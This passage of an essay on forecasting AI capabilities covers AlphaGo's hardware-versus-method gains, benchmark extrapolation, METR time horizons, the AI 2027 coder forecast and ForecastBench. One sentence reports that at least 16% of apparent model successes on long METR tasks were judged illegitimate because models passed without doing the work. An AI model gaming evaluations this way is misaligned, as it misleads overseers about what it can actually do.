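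Brundage thought people were overestimating the jump. The comparison left out the newest rivals, which had also begun to use neural networks. Facebook's Darkforest had gained two or three ranks in a few months to reach 5 dan, and an experimental version of Zen briefly reached 7 dan in January 2016. AlphaGo also had a large collection of human games and a team of 15 to 20 people, while other programs had teams of one or two.

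Most of his argument concerned hardware. AlphaGo ran its networks on graphics processors (GPUs), which do this much faster than ordinary processors (CPUs). DeepMind had tested it on different machines:

| Hardware | Elo rating |
|---|---|
| Crazy Stone: 32 CPUs, no GPU | 1929 |
| AlphaGo: 48 CPUs, 1 GPU | 2181 |
| AlphaGo: 48 CPUs, 2 GPUs | 2738 |
| AlphaGo: 48 CPUs, 8 GPUs | 2890 |
| AlphaGo: 1,202 CPUs, 176 GPUs | 3140 |
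| AlphaGo: 1,920 CPUs, 280 GPUs | 3168 |

Brundage pointed out that AlphaGo running on one GPU was only slightly better than Crazy Stone, and perhaps no better than the latest Zen. More hardware alone raised its rating from about 2200, an amateur's level, to well over 3000, a professional's. He added that if DeepMind had started 10 or 20 years later with the same methods, better hardware might have taken the program from amateur to superhuman in one step.

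The same table weakens this argument, because more than half of the improvement came from adding a second GPU. The one-GPU version ran 40 searches at once, and they were probably waiting for a single chip to evaluate their positions. With two GPUs, AlphaGo was already 809 points above Crazy Stone, or about three and a half ranks, on a machine that a university group could have bought. Going from 8 GPUs to 280 added only 278 points.

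DeepMind's test of AlphaGo without its networks also shows how much the method mattered. On the single machine, a version that relied on random play and simple patterns was rated 1457, far below Crazy Stone, while the full version was rated 2890. The extra hardware helped mainly because the networks could use it. It therefore makes little sense to divide the jump between hardware and method, since neither would have achieved much without the other.

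Zen's later results support this. In August 2016, running without a GPU or a value network, it lost to a 9-dan professional despite a two-stone head start. Later that year, on one computer with four GPUs, it won one game of a three-game match against another 9-dan, Cho Chikun, without a handicap. In July 2017 it beat the first professional 2–0, also without a handicap. These are very few games, but they suggest that a program could reach professional level without hundreds of GPUs once the design was public. They don't show that a small team would have found the design as quickly as DeepMind did, because Zen's developers could read DeepMind's paper.

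The collection of human games looks like the least important of Brundage's factors, since AlphaGo Zero later did without them. He had said at the time that this was an open question. His point about effort, which Yudkowsky's reading leaves out, seems to me much stronger. The old trend reflected what a few people could do in their spare time or on university budgets, so it could not show what a company would achieve by assigning a large team to the problem.

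### Brundage's forecast for the Lee Sedol match

Before the match in March 2016, the version that had beaten Fan was about 360 points below Lee. That gap implies an 11% chance of winning each game and about a 1% chance of winning a five-game match. Jonathan Schaeffer, who had led the work on the draughts program Chinook, bet on Lee, though he thought a program might pass the top players within a year or two. The professional Hajin Lee gave each side a 50% chance. Both forecasts appear in Scientific American's *Go Players React to Computer Defeat*.

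Brundage estimated how much AlphaGo would gain from more thinking time. DeepMind's hardware tests had allowed two seconds a move, and he assumed about five minutes a move for the match. If longer thinking is equivalent to more hardware, that is 150 times as much computing, or about 7.2 doublings. He extended the curve relating GPUs to ratings and found that the extra computing might be enough to reach Lee's level of about 3500.

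The calculation can be roughly reproduced. Going from 8 GPUs to 280 took 5.1 doublings and added 278 points, or 54 per doubling. At that rate, another 7.2 doublings would add about 390 points and bring the largest version to 3560. The last increase, from 176 GPUs to 280, added only 42 points per doubling, and at that rate the largest version would reach 3470.

The estimate of five minutes a move was probably too high. Each player had two hours plus a few one-minute extensions, so over 100 moves the average would be little more than a minute. That gives about 5.2 doublings and a rating near 3450. AlphaGo also searched during its opponent's turns, which would make up some of the difference. All these estimates suggest a close match, which was already a large change from a 1% chance.

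Brundage also looked at evidence beyond the hardware curve. He knew that DeepMind was improving every part of the program and had hired Fan to help. He took the confidence of DeepMind's co-founder Demis Hassabis as further evidence, since Hassabis could see how the new version did against the old one. He concluded that AlphaGo had a very good chance of winning. *AlphaGo tutorial slides* list the program that played Lee as version 18 and the one in the paper as version 13, so the 4–1 result does not test the hardware curve by itself. The curve was useful mainly because it showed that a gap of 360 points could close without any new idea. People who judged AlphaGo by its October games overlooked the five months of rapid development that followed.

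### Allowing for a larger effort

A forecaster who extends a trend should ask what would happen if a large, well-funded team took up the task. People could have asked this about Go before AlphaGo. Brundage reports that game-AI specialists at a gathering in about 2015 generally agreed that a concerted effort by Google or a similar company could speed up progress.

In 2014 a rich company could have given a program like Crazy Stone 60 times as many processors, which is about six doublings. Grace had found that each doubling added around 100 Elo points, and less at higher levels, so six doublings would have added at most about 600. That is equivalent to about two and a half stones of the four-stone handicap that programs still needed. The real gain would have been smaller, because programs spread over many machines use the extra power less efficiently. In 2011 a version of MoGo with 720 processor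 cores was still taking a six-stone handicap against professionals. More hardware could therefore have closed part of the gap, but closing the rest would have required a better method.

There were signs of a promising new method by the end of 2014. The Chessprogramming wiki describes a neural network that Christopher Clark and Amos Storkey trained on professional games, which beat the traditional program GNU Go 86% of the time without search. GNU Go was weak, and the network won only 12% of its games against the stronger program Fuego. But it had been improving on a part of the game that search handled badly, and several of the people who later built AlphaGo published similar work in 2015. A forecaster who read those papers knew that the method was promising and that a large company was interested in it.

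This should change the early side of a forecast more than the late side. Suppose that in 2014 someone gave a 15% chance of an even win against a professional by the end of 2017 if only small teams kept working, and 60% if a large company joined in. If they thought a company had a 40% chance of joining, the overall probability was

0.6 × 15% + 0.4 × 60% = 33%

The chance of an early result more than doubles, even though the forecaster still puts the chance of a company joining below 50%. Late dates remain possible because a company may never join, or may join and fail.

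The adjustment should be smaller where large companies already spend heavily, because another tenfold increase in effort is then much harder. It should be largest for tasks like Go in 2014, where a few people had produced the whole trend, more hardware was known to help, and a method that worked elsewhere had only just been tried on them.

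## Forecasting language-model performance from other tests and from computing power

Chess and Go ratings covered every level from beginner to champion. A language-model benchmark usually covers a much narrower range. Its scores are informative only between a floor (zero, or the level of guessing) and a ceiling. Ho and colleagues note that GPT and its successor GPT-2 would both score 0% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, although GPT-2 was much more capable. In their example of the ceiling, OpenAI's later models o1 and o3 would both get nearly everything right on WinoGrande, an older test of common sense.

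Scores near 0% or 100% are also hard to extrapolate, because steady progress barely changes them. On a 200-question test, the difference between scoring 1% and 2% is two correct answers, which could easily be luck.

Leading benchmarks often saturate within two years of release, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026). A forecaster may therefore have only a year or two of useful scores on the relevant test, and has to estimate the rest of the trend from other data.

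### Two-step forecasting

*Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues, 2025) compares six ways of predicting the best models' benchmark scores. The direct methods fit an S-curve to the best scores so far on a benchmark, against either the models' release dates or the computing power used to train them. The two-step methods first fit a straight line to the best models' results on a general measure of ability, against either release date or the logarithm of training compute. They then use an S-curve to convert the general measure into a score on the target benchmark. The line can be fitted using models that were never tested on that benchmark, and the S-curve can be fitted using models that were never the best of their time.

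Pimpale and colleagues tried two general measures. One was an Elo rating from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two models' answers and vote for the one they prefer. The other was a principal component, a weighted average of a model's scores on many benchmarks, with weights chosen to capture as much of the difference between models as possible. Elo does not saturate, and nearly every leading model has a rating. But, as in chess, ratings can be compared only within the same pool, and Chatbot Arena's ratings measure what voters like.

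To test the methods on past data, they sorted 38 models by release date and split them into four groups. They fitted each method to the oldest group and predicted the next one, then fitted it to the two oldest and predicted the third, and so on. The table gives the typical (root-mean-square) error for the best models, in percentage points, averaged over six benchmarks.

| Route to the benchmark score | Starting from training compute | Starting from release date |
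|---|---|---|
| Direct | 11.9 | 12.5 |
| Through Elo | 19.7 | 9.5 |
| Through the principal component | 10.5 | 8.2 |

Release date gave better forecasts than compute in both two-step methods, probably because it also reflects improvements in training methods. Forecasting through a general measure was more accurate in three of the four cases and much less accurate in the fourth. I would not put much weight on the smaller differences, since each group contained only a few leading models. Some of the test periods were also as short as two months, so the errors are weak evidence of how accurate forecasts a year or more ahead would be.

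Pimpale and colleagues then forecast scores on three benchmarks for agents, which are models that work through a task with tools such as a command line. SWE-bench Verified consists of real software bugs to fix, Cybench of cybersecurity challenges, and RE-Bench of research engineering problems in machine learning. They predicted Elo from release date and then benchmark scores from Elo, because most leading models lacked the scores needed to compute the principal component.

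| Benchmark | Forecast for January 2026, simple set-up | Forecast for January 2026, best set-up | Later milestone, with 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 54% | 87% | 90% in March 2026 (October 2025 to September 2027) |
| Cybench | 55% | 66% | 90% in December 2026 (April 2026 to April 2029) |
| RE-Bench | 0.73 | no forecast | 1.0 in December 2026 (August 2025 to May 2033) |

The set-up, meaning the software and instructions around the model, strongly affects scores. Claude 3.5 Sonnet fixed about 33% of the SWE-bench bugs with the simple set-up and 62% with the best public one. The milestones for the first two benchmarks assume the best set-up. With the simple one, models would not reach 90% on SWE-bench until January 2028.

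Anthropic reported 80.9% on SWE-bench Verified for Claude Opus 4.5, which it released in November 2025. The forecast for the best set-up was therefore about six points too high, a smaller error than the backtest would suggest. The forecast for Cybench was too low, since Claude Sonnet 4.5 had solved 76.5% of the challenges by autumn 2025, though it had ten attempts at each. The range for RE-Bench was nearly eight years wide, so almost any result would have fitted it.

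Most of the language models used to make these forecasts came out before reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. OpenAI introduced the first, o1, in September 2024. Pimpale and colleagues warned that their forecasts might be too cautious as a result. This may explain the error in the Cybench forecast, but not the one in the SWE-bench forecast.

### Ability, difficulty and slope

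Ho and colleagues do without a separate general measure and infer ability from all the benchmarks at once. Each model has an ability, and each benchmark has a difficulty and a slope:

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−slope × (ability − difficulty)))

As in the Elo formula, a model whose ability equals a benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. A steep slope means that the benchmark's tasks are about equally hard. Ho and colleagues fitted the formula to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, choosing the abilities, difficulties and slopes that best matched the scores overall. Two models can be placed on the same scale without having taken the same tests, as long as other models' scores link those tests.

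WinoGrande sets the scale's zero point and unit size. GPT-4 has an ability of 1.60 and GPT-5 has 2.65. Although the fit uses no dates, the ability of the best models rose almost linearly over time, by 0.55 units a year (95% interval 0.45 to 0.67).

Suppose the best model scores 30% on a benchmark where guessing earns nothing, and a typical professional scores 80%. Solving the formula for ability puts the model 0.85/slope below the benchmark's difficulty and the professional 1.39/slope above it, a gap of 2.23/slope. With a slope of 2, the gap is 1.12 units, which would take two years to close at 0.55 units a year. The model would score just over 56% after one year. If its score instead kept rising by about 18 points a year, as it did over the past year, it would take almost three years to match the professional.

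The slope matters more than the rate of progress, as the years to reach the professional's 80% show:

| Slope | At 0.45 units a year | At 0.55 | At 0.67 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.0 | 4.1 | 3.3 |
| 2 | 2.5 | 2.0 | 1.7 |
| 4 | 1.2 | 1.0 | 0.8 |

A forecaster can estimate the slope only if models of different abilities have clearly different scores on the benchmark. Most models score near zero on a new, hard benchmark, and Ho and colleagues think their method overestimates the difficulty of such benchmarks. A score of 30% is much more useful when several older models have scored 5%, 10% and 20%.

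A single ability score also doesn't show which tasks a model is unusually good or bad at. Claude models did better on SWE-bench Verified than their overall ability predicted, and worse on GeoBench, which tests whether a model can identify where a photograph was taken. For benchmarks like these, it may be safer to extrapolate from the benchmark's own scores once there are enough of them.

The rate of progress can also change. A line fitted in September 2024 would have slightly underestimated progress over the following year, when reasoning models arrived. Ho and colleagues later found that progress had sped up from 0.35 to 0.69 units a year around April 2024. But their test for such changes is not very reliable, since it wrongly detected one in 38% of simulations that had none.

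Progress may have sped up again since then. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, examined Anthropic's internal data in autumn 2026. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that the company's models had improved 1.9 times as fast on a benchmark index since October 2025 as in the previous year and a half (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). If the best models everywhere sped up by the same factor from 0.69 units a year, the two-year forecast above would shrink to about ten months.

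That condition is very uncertain. The index covers tasks that are easy to check, and Anthropic removed from the public report most of the evidence METR had found most useful. The result also depends on unreleased models. Zvi concedes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone who looked only at public models could still argue that progress jumped once, at Claude Mythos, without a lasting change of pace.

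### What computing power adds

A forecast from release dates assumes that whatever drove progress will continue. Ho and colleagues also split the yearly gain into computing power and better methods:

ability = k × ln(training compute) + quality of methods

They estimated k from three families of Meta's LLaMA models, each trained in the same way at several sizes, and got an average of 0.168. At that value, ten times the compute adds 0.39 units. Compute for the largest training runs grew about 4.9-fold a year, according to *Forecasting AI Forecasting*, a 2025 post that uses data from the research group Epoch AI. That growth adds 0.27 units a year, and better methods add about 0.30. The sum is close to the observed 0.55 mostly because Ho and colleagues attributed to better methods whatever improvement compute did not explain.

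The split is useful if a forecaster expects compute to grow more slowly. If it grew only 2.2-fold a year, half as fast on a logarithmic scale, ability would rise by 0.43 units a year, and the forecast would lengthen from two years to 2.6. But the exact split is too uncertain to rely on heavily, because k ranged from 0.12 to 0.20 across the three families and the estimated saving in compute from better methods ranged from nothing to 50-fold a year.

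### Time horizons

METR measures ability in units that are easier to picture. People with the right skills do a set of tasks, mostly in software, and METR records how long they take. It then runs AI models on the same tasks and fits an S-curve for each model:

probability of success = 1 / (1 + (task time / horizon)^β)

The horizon is the length of task that the model completes half the time, and β measures how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. In late 2025, METR measured a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, and a task length of 27 minutes for an 80% success rate, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. Those two figures imply a β of about 0.58, so the model should complete 43% of tasks that take a person eight hours and 22% of those that take 40 hours.

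Most of the horizons below come from Lee (2026), *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*. The last comes from Faster, Please!'s *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it*.

| Model | Date | 50% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours (range 5 to 66) |
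| Claude Mythos Preview | May 2026 | about 16 hours |

These points lie close to a straight line on a logarithmic scale, so the horizon doubles at roughly regular intervals. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) puts the doubling time at 196 days since 2019 and 131 days since 2023.

If expert-level performance means completing software tasks that take a professional a working month (about 167 hours), it is 3.8 doublings from Claude Opus 4.6's 12-hour horizon. The horizon would reach that level in June 2027 at the faster pace and in February 2028 at the slower one. The starting point is just as uncertain as the pace. At the faster pace, starting from 5 hours would move the date to late 2027, and starting from 66 hours would move it to July 2026.

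The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus objects that succeeding half the time is a low standard, and adds that nobody has data for 95% or 99% (Marcus, *Misplaced panic over AI progress*). Extending the curve for Claude Opus 4.5 gives a 95% horizon of about two minutes, though that is far outside the range where the fit is trustworthy. But the 50% and 80% horizons have grown at similar rates, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*. If the 80% horizon stays about a fifth of the 50% horizon, requiring 80% success delays any forecast date by 2.3 doublings, or about ten months. At least up to 80%, then, the objection changes the date more than it undermines the method.

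A more immediate problem is that the top of the trend, the part most relevant to a forecast, is also the least reliable. METR is running out of hard tasks. As of October 2026, the best model's horizon was 16 hours "or more", because few tasks in the set are long enough to show where it fails. Metavert also reports that reviewers judged at least 16% of apparent successes on tasks longer than eight hours illegitimate, because the model had found a way to pass without doing the work.

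### A curve that levels off

Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, fitted an S-curve to METR's horizons for 15 leading models, from GPT-2 in 2019 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025. Growth on an S-curve looks exponential at first, then slows as it approaches a ceiling. METR had also tried an S-curve and found that the slowdown lay far in the future, but Ge and colleagues found that it had already begun, on 6 June 2025.

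Their curve fits better by their own measure, with an average squared error of 27 against 340 for METR's exponential. The comparison is unfair, as they acknowledge, because they minimised errors in horizon length, while METR minimised errors in its logarithm. Measured in minutes, a 10% error on a three-hour horizon counts for more than a tenfold error on GPT-3.5's 30-second horizon, so their fit depends almost entirely on the last few models.

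Later results have exceeded this simple curve. An S-curve grows fastest at half its ceiling. In June 2025 the best horizon was still below the three hours that GPT-5 reached that August, so the ceiling had to be below six hours. Claude Opus 4.6 might just have fitted under it, because its 12-hour estimate has a wide uncertainty range, but Claude Mythos Preview, at about 16 hours, does not.

Ge and colleagues also proposed a model that multiplies two S-curves. One represents the underlying language model, whose fastest growth came in November 2024. The other represents reasoning, whose fastest growth they projected for June 2026. They prove that a product of several such curves, each starting later than the last, keeps growing fast until the final one levels off. On this view, extending METR's line assumes that another breakthrough as large as reasoning will arrive before growth from reasoning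 levels off. They present this as a plausible alternative and accept that exponential growth may continue.

The two-part model and METR's trend give similar horizons until about July 2026, so nothing measured before then can decide between them. After that they part quickly. If the horizon was 16 hours in May 2026, METR's doubling times imply 34 to 49 hours by early December, while the two-part model implies that growth is slowing down. METR's current tasks cannot show which is right. Three kinds of observation could:

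- horizons measured on new tasks that take people a week or more
- the 80% horizon, which was only 3 to 4 hours in October 2026 and so still has room to grow on the existing tasks
- progress on combined scales such as that of Ho and colleagues, which can add harder benchmarks as old ones saturate.

Only the combined scales have produced much evidence so far. METR found that Anthropic's pace of progress had roughly doubled by October 2026, which is hard to reconcile with a levelling-off that began in the summer. But this finding concerns one company and a different measure, and another S-curve may follow the one from reasoning. The post *METR Time Horizons* gives another reason to expect slower growth in 2026 or 2027. Part of the recent speed came from increased spending on reinforcement learning, in which models learn by trial and error, and that spending can't keep growing at the same rate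 once it is a large share of all training.

### The AI 2027 coding forecast

*AI 2027*, published in April 2025, is a scenario in which AI systems take over AI research within a few years. It rests partly on *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025), which predicts when an AI company will have a "superhuman coder". The term is defined as a system that can do any coding task the company's best engineer does, but much faster and more cheaply.

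One of their two methods extends METR's trend, starting from an 80% horizon of 15 minutes in March 2025 and a doubling time of 4.5 months. The forecaster then has to decide what horizon a superhuman coder needs. Jurkovic's median was a month and a half of working time, while Lifland's was ten years because he thought real work is harder than METR's tasks of the same length.

They also thought it about as likely that the doubling time would shrink as that it would stay constant, since someone who can do a one-month project may need little extra skill for a two-month one. In that case, each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. Without their smaller adjustments, the arithmetic gives these dates:

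| Horizon needed | Constant doubling time | Each doubling 10% shorter |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 months | December 2028 | August 2027 |
| 10 years | April 2031 | April 2028 |

If each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, all the doublings together take at most 4.5/0.1 = 45 months, however many there are. The horizon would become infinite by December 2028, so it hardly matters whether the coder needs a horizon of ten years or a thousand. This assumption largely determines the forecast before the forecaster looks at any data.

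The data so far cannot show whether the doubling time is shrinking. The 80% horizon rose from 15 minutes to 3 or 4 hours by October 2026, nearly four doublings in 19 months or less. That fits the assumed doubling time of 4.5 months quite well, but with a shrinking doubling time the same rise would have taken only about two months less.

The other method forecasts when AI will reach a given benchmark score, then adds time for what the benchmark leaves out. Lifland and Jurkovic used five tasks from RE-Bench, on which the median professional scores 0.66 after eight hours and the best AI system scored about 0.6. They estimated that the best human would average 1.5, and an S-curve fitted to past scores reached that level in 2026. They then listed the gaps that would remain between such a system and a superhuman coder, and estimated how many months each would take to close at the 2024 rate of progress.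 FutureSearch, a forecasting company, supplied a third set of estimates.

| Gap | Lifland | Jurkovic | FutureSearch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longer tasks | 18 | 16 | 12.7 |
| Large, complex codebases | 3 | 3 | 11 |
| Working without ready-made tests or feedback | 6 | 3 | 18.3 |
| Several connected projects at once | 1.4 | 1.2 | 2 |
| Skills specific to AI companies | 1.7 | 0.4 | 2.4 |
| Cost and speed | 6.9 | 6 | 13.5 |
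| Anything else | 5.5 | 3 | 14.7 |

The medians add up to roughly 43 months for Lifland, 33 for Jurkovic and 75 for FutureSearch. The forecasters expected AI to speed up its own development along the way, so their final dates were earlier than these sums imply: 2028 for Lifland, 2027 for Jurkovic and 2032 for FutureSearch.

A few of the estimates of these gaps are based on some data, but many of the others are guesses. To estimate the effect of missing feedback, Jurkovic compared METR's tidy tasks with its messier ones. On tasks shorter than an hour, models reached a 60% success rate on the messy tasks 15 months after they had reached it on the tidy ones. On longer tasks the lag was seven months, measured at a much lower success rate. This comparison is a good way to measure a gap, and forecasters could use it in other professions. Jurkovic then reduced his estimate to three months because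 he expected that systems able to handle very long projects would already have closed much of the gap.

The estimates for missing feedback differ by a factor of six, and benchmark scores alone cannot resolve this kind of disagreement. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* makes a similar point about Lifland and the company Mechanize, who disagree about how much benchmarks can tell us about progress towards human-level AI.

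The dates were also sensitive to details of the model. In May 2025, a month after publication, Lifland responded to criticism by moving his median from August 2027 to February 2029 for the extended trend, and from December 2028 to March 2030 for the benchmark and gaps. Most of the change came from treating diminishing returns in software research more carefully, not from any slowdown in AI.

Evidence from 2026 is mixed. Zvi reads METR's report on Anthropic as putting the acceleration of AI research several months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, looks at how people inside OpenAI and Google use AI. At an 80% success rate, the length of real tasks that AI completed at OpenAI grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than METR's trend or *AI 2027* would imply. Both can be true if AI helps researchers a great deal with well-defined pieces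 of work but is only slowly becoming able to do the whole job. Naam's kind of evidence seems to me more relevant to forecasting when AI will do an expert's job, though four months at one company is a short record.

### ForecastBench

ForecastBench, run by the Forecasting Research Institute, shows how several of these methods did on a single question. Models and people estimate the probability of future events, such as a rise in an inflation measure. Their Brier score is the average squared error of these estimates, so always answering 50% scores 0.25 and a perfect forecaster scores 0. The expert level is the median forecast of a group of superforecasters, which is harder to match than a typical member's forecast.

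In the first results, the median forecast of the general public beat every model, and the superforecasters beat the public. Models' accuracy improved with the logarithm of their training compute, and the fitted line reached the superforecasters' level at 6.5 × 10^26 operations. *Forecasting AI Forecasting* pointed out that xAI's Grok 3 had already used about 4.6 × 10^26 in February 2025. With compute growing 4.9-fold a year, the largest models would pass the threshold around May 2025. But the threshold's 95% interval ran from 10^26 to almost 10^29 operations, which corresponds to dates from before Grok 3 to June 2028. The same post also fitted lines, each through three data points, to the best scores by release date. These reached the superforecasters' level in December 2028 or May 2034, depending on whether unresolved questions counted.

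By October 2025, with many more results available, Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger reported in *How well can large language models predict the future?* that the best model, GPT-4.5, scored 0.101 and the superforecasters 0.081. The public had dropped to 22nd place. The best models' scores were improving by 0.016 a year, and the trend line reached the superforecasters' score in November 2026, with a 95% interval from December 2025 to January 2028. Dividing the gap between GPT-4.5 and the superforecasters by that rate gives an earlier date, about 15 months after the model's release in February 2025, because GPT-4.5 was ahead of the trend line.

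In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems had probably matched the superforecasters. The best system, from Cassi AI, was statistically indistinguishable from them in accuracy (p = 0.41).

| Basis of the forecast | Projected parity | Compared with July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | about May 2025 | 14 months early |
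| Release date, three points, all questions | December 2028 | 29 months late |
| Release date, three points, resolved questions only | May 2034 | almost 8 years late |
| Release date, results to October 2025 | November 2026 | 4 months late |

The line with the most data and the shortest extrapolation did best, as expected. Luck also helped a little, because the line described models with basic instructions and no access to news, whereas Cassi's system searches for information and combines several models. The comparison with people is also becoming dated, because the superforecasters last answered questions in 2024 and the institute has to adjust statistically for the different questions since then.

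About half of the questions come from prediction markets, and entrants can see the market price for these. GPT-4.5 mostly copied it. In *The Copier Line*, Dominus (2026) checked every entrant with enough resolved market questions and found none that reliably beat the price it had been given. Cassi's system and the superforecasters came closest. On those questions, parity may mean little more than that both follow the market price and their changes seldom make it less accurate. According to Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*, some superforecasters had also foreseen that, with new systems entering every two weeks, one would eventually pass the human score by chance.

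Head-to-head contests on the forecasting site Metaculus avoid some of these difficulties, because people and programs answer the same questions at the same time. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, gives the average score of a team of the ten best programs against a team of ten professionals, where zero means a tie:

| Season | Programs' score against professionals |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
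| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.3 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.3 |

A forecaster extending this series in mid-2025 would have concluded that programs were falling behind. A year later, the difference was too small to distinguish from chance. In the individual rankings for summer 2026, the best program finished behind four of the ten professionals and ahead of the other six, so it was better than a typical professional but not yet as good as the best. An AI system finished first in another Metaculus contest, the seasonal cup, in September 2026, according to the Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*.

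These contests mostly use questions about single events. Experts quoted in Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* thought that in November 2026 AI systems were still worse than the best superforecasters at conditional questions, such as how an election result would change the chance of a stock market crash. They expected gradual improvement, but the benchmark to measure it was still some months away.

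## Forecasting tasks that AI can hardly do yet

All the methods so far start from systems that can already do part of the task. When scores are close to zero, there is almost no trend to extrapolate. Suppose the best system answered one question in 200 correctly last year and two this year. A straight line through those scores reaches 100% in 198 years. Fitting an S-curve helps little, because many different S-curves fit scores this close to zero.

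A forecaster who starts from intermediate skill meets this problem too, whenever an expert's job includes parts that AI cannot yet do.

### Erdil's case against extrapolation

In an article for Epoch AI's newsletter, *What AI can currently do is not the story*, Ege Erdil (2025) uses the term "pre-emergence tasks" for tasks that humans can do and current AI cannot do, or does very poorly. He would forecast progress on these from the difficulty of the task: how much computing the brain needs for it, how much training data exists, and how expensive it is to tell a system whether it succeeded. Where AI already has some minimal competence, he thinks extrapolation is often the more reliable way to predict the rate of progress.

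Several people who wrote about AI's prospects expected future systems to resemble those of their day. In 2013 the researchers Frey and Osborne estimated which jobs computers might take over, and assumed that a programmer would have to write rules for every contingency. Systems that learn from examples soon proved that assumption wrong. Economists then began to describe AI as "prediction machines", which fit the systems of 2012 to 2019 but not the later ones that wrote text and drew pictures. In 2016 the AI researcher Andrew Ng published a table of what AI could and couldn't do, which doesn't mention question answering, image generation, programming or mathematics.

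These examples show that people misjudge which tasks AI will learn next. They are weaker evidence about dates, because none of them extrapolated a measured trend, and Ng was describing the AI of 2016. Erdil also picked them knowing how things had turned out. The closest to a numerical extrapolation is from 2012, when the economist Robin Hanson asked AI experts how far the field had come towards human level over the previous 20 years. At the rate they reported, reaching human level would take a century or more.

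Erdil's main target is a 2024 estimate by the economist Daron Acemoglu that AI would raise economic output by only 0.7% over ten years. Erdil reconstructs it roughly as follows:

- Language models could affect about 20% of tasks, measured by wages, and automation would pay for itself on 23% of those, which leaves 4.6% of tasks.
- On these tasks AI saves 30% of labour costs. Labour is half of the total cost, so the total falls by 15%, and productivity rises by 1/0.85 − 1, or 17.6%.
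- Multiplying 4.6% by 17.6% gives 0.8%.

He accepts this as an estimate for a slightly better version of existing language models. But the 20% is the share that AI could affect when the estimate was made, and the forecast is for a decade later. If the share rose to 60% and nothing else changed, the same arithmetic would give 2.4%. The objection is good, but it doesn't give forecasters another share to use.

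### A forecast from the human brain

For pre-emergence tasks, Erdil starts from the fact that the brain can do them. The brain's resources must therefore be enough to build a neural network that can do them as well. He lists four:

- about 10^15 operations a second to run the network
- about 10^24 operations to train it, because a person lives for about a billion seconds by the age of 30
- a learning algorithm much smaller than 100 megabytes, the limit set by the size of the genome, which an evolutionary search could find with far fewer than 10^45 operations
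- as much training data as a person takes in over those years.

The figure of 10^45 is a physical limit on how much useful computation could have taken place during evolution. Erdil thinks that AI developers already have the computing power and, for most tasks, the data, but lack an algorithm as good as the brain's.

Nobody knows how much computing it will take to find one. Erdil assumes that the answer lies somewhere between what developers had spent in total by early 2025, probably 10^26 to 10^30 operations, and 10^45. He treats every tenfold step in that range as equally likely to contain the answer. That leaves 15 to 19 steps. If total spending rises a thousandfold by 2030, developers will cover three of them, so

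chance of success = 3/19 to 3/15 = 16% to 20%

Erdil rounds this to 20% and then halves it in case the whole approach is wrong, which gives a 10% chance of human-level AI by 2030. He thinks the true figure is significantly higher, because developers can make up for a worse algorithm with more training.

A thousandfold increase in just under five years requires roughly fourfold growth a year. That is reasonable, since computing power for the largest training runs has been growing 4.9-fold. The other assumptions are harder to check, but it is easy to see how much they matter:

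| Assumptions | Chance by 2030, before halving |
|---|---|
| Erdil's own | 16–20% |
| Computing grows half as fast on a logarithmic scale | 8–10% |
| Upper limit of 10^40 instead of 10^45 | 21–30% |
| Half of the probability lies in the next six tenfold steps | 25% |

The result is fairly stable, but mostly because of how Erdil set up the calculation. Spreading probability evenly over 15 or more steps will always give any three of them a modest share.

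The weakest assumption is that computing power measures how much developers have searched for algorithms. Developers use much of their computing power to train and run a few large models, which tests few new algorithms. But researchers choose what to try, whereas evolution relied on random mutation, so researchers may need far less computing power than evolution did. The first error makes the forecast too early and the second makes it too late, and nobody knows which is larger.

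The estimate of the brain's computing power matters less. If the brain performed 10^18 operations a second, training would take 10^27 operations, about twice what xAI used for Grok 3 in February 2025. At recent growth rates, the required hardware would arrive only about six months later. The condition on data is more doubtful, since a person's experience includes years of handling objects and working with colleagues, and no comparable records exist for much of that.

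The calculation also gives one probability for human-level AI in general, so it can't show when AI will learn a particular task. For that, Erdil relies on Moravec's paradox, the observation that machines do poorly at seeing and moving but well at much of what people find difficult. Evolution had a very long time to improve our algorithms for perception and movement, but little time for scientific reasoning. He therefore expected AI to reach human level sooner in science than in perception and movement, even though an influential 2023 study had treated scientific skill as a sign that a job would be less affected by language models. His prediction has held up well so far. In *OpenAI GPT-5.6*, Alberto points out that by July 2026 leading models had refuted a conjecture of the mathematician Paul Erdős but still failed at most of a set of simple video games.

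### Moravec's dates

Hans Moravec, after whom the paradox is named, was already making forecasts from the brain in the 1970s. Moravec (2004), in *Robot Predictions Evolution*, describes how they changed:

| Made in | Brain's operations per second | When a machine would have that power |
|---|---|---|
| 1974 | 10^12 | in about ten years, with an effort like the Apollo programme |
| Late 1970s | 10^12 | in about 20 years, as a supercomputer |
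| Mid-1980s | 10^13 | 2020 or 2030, for $10,000 |
| 1990s | 10^14 | about 2030, for $1,000 |

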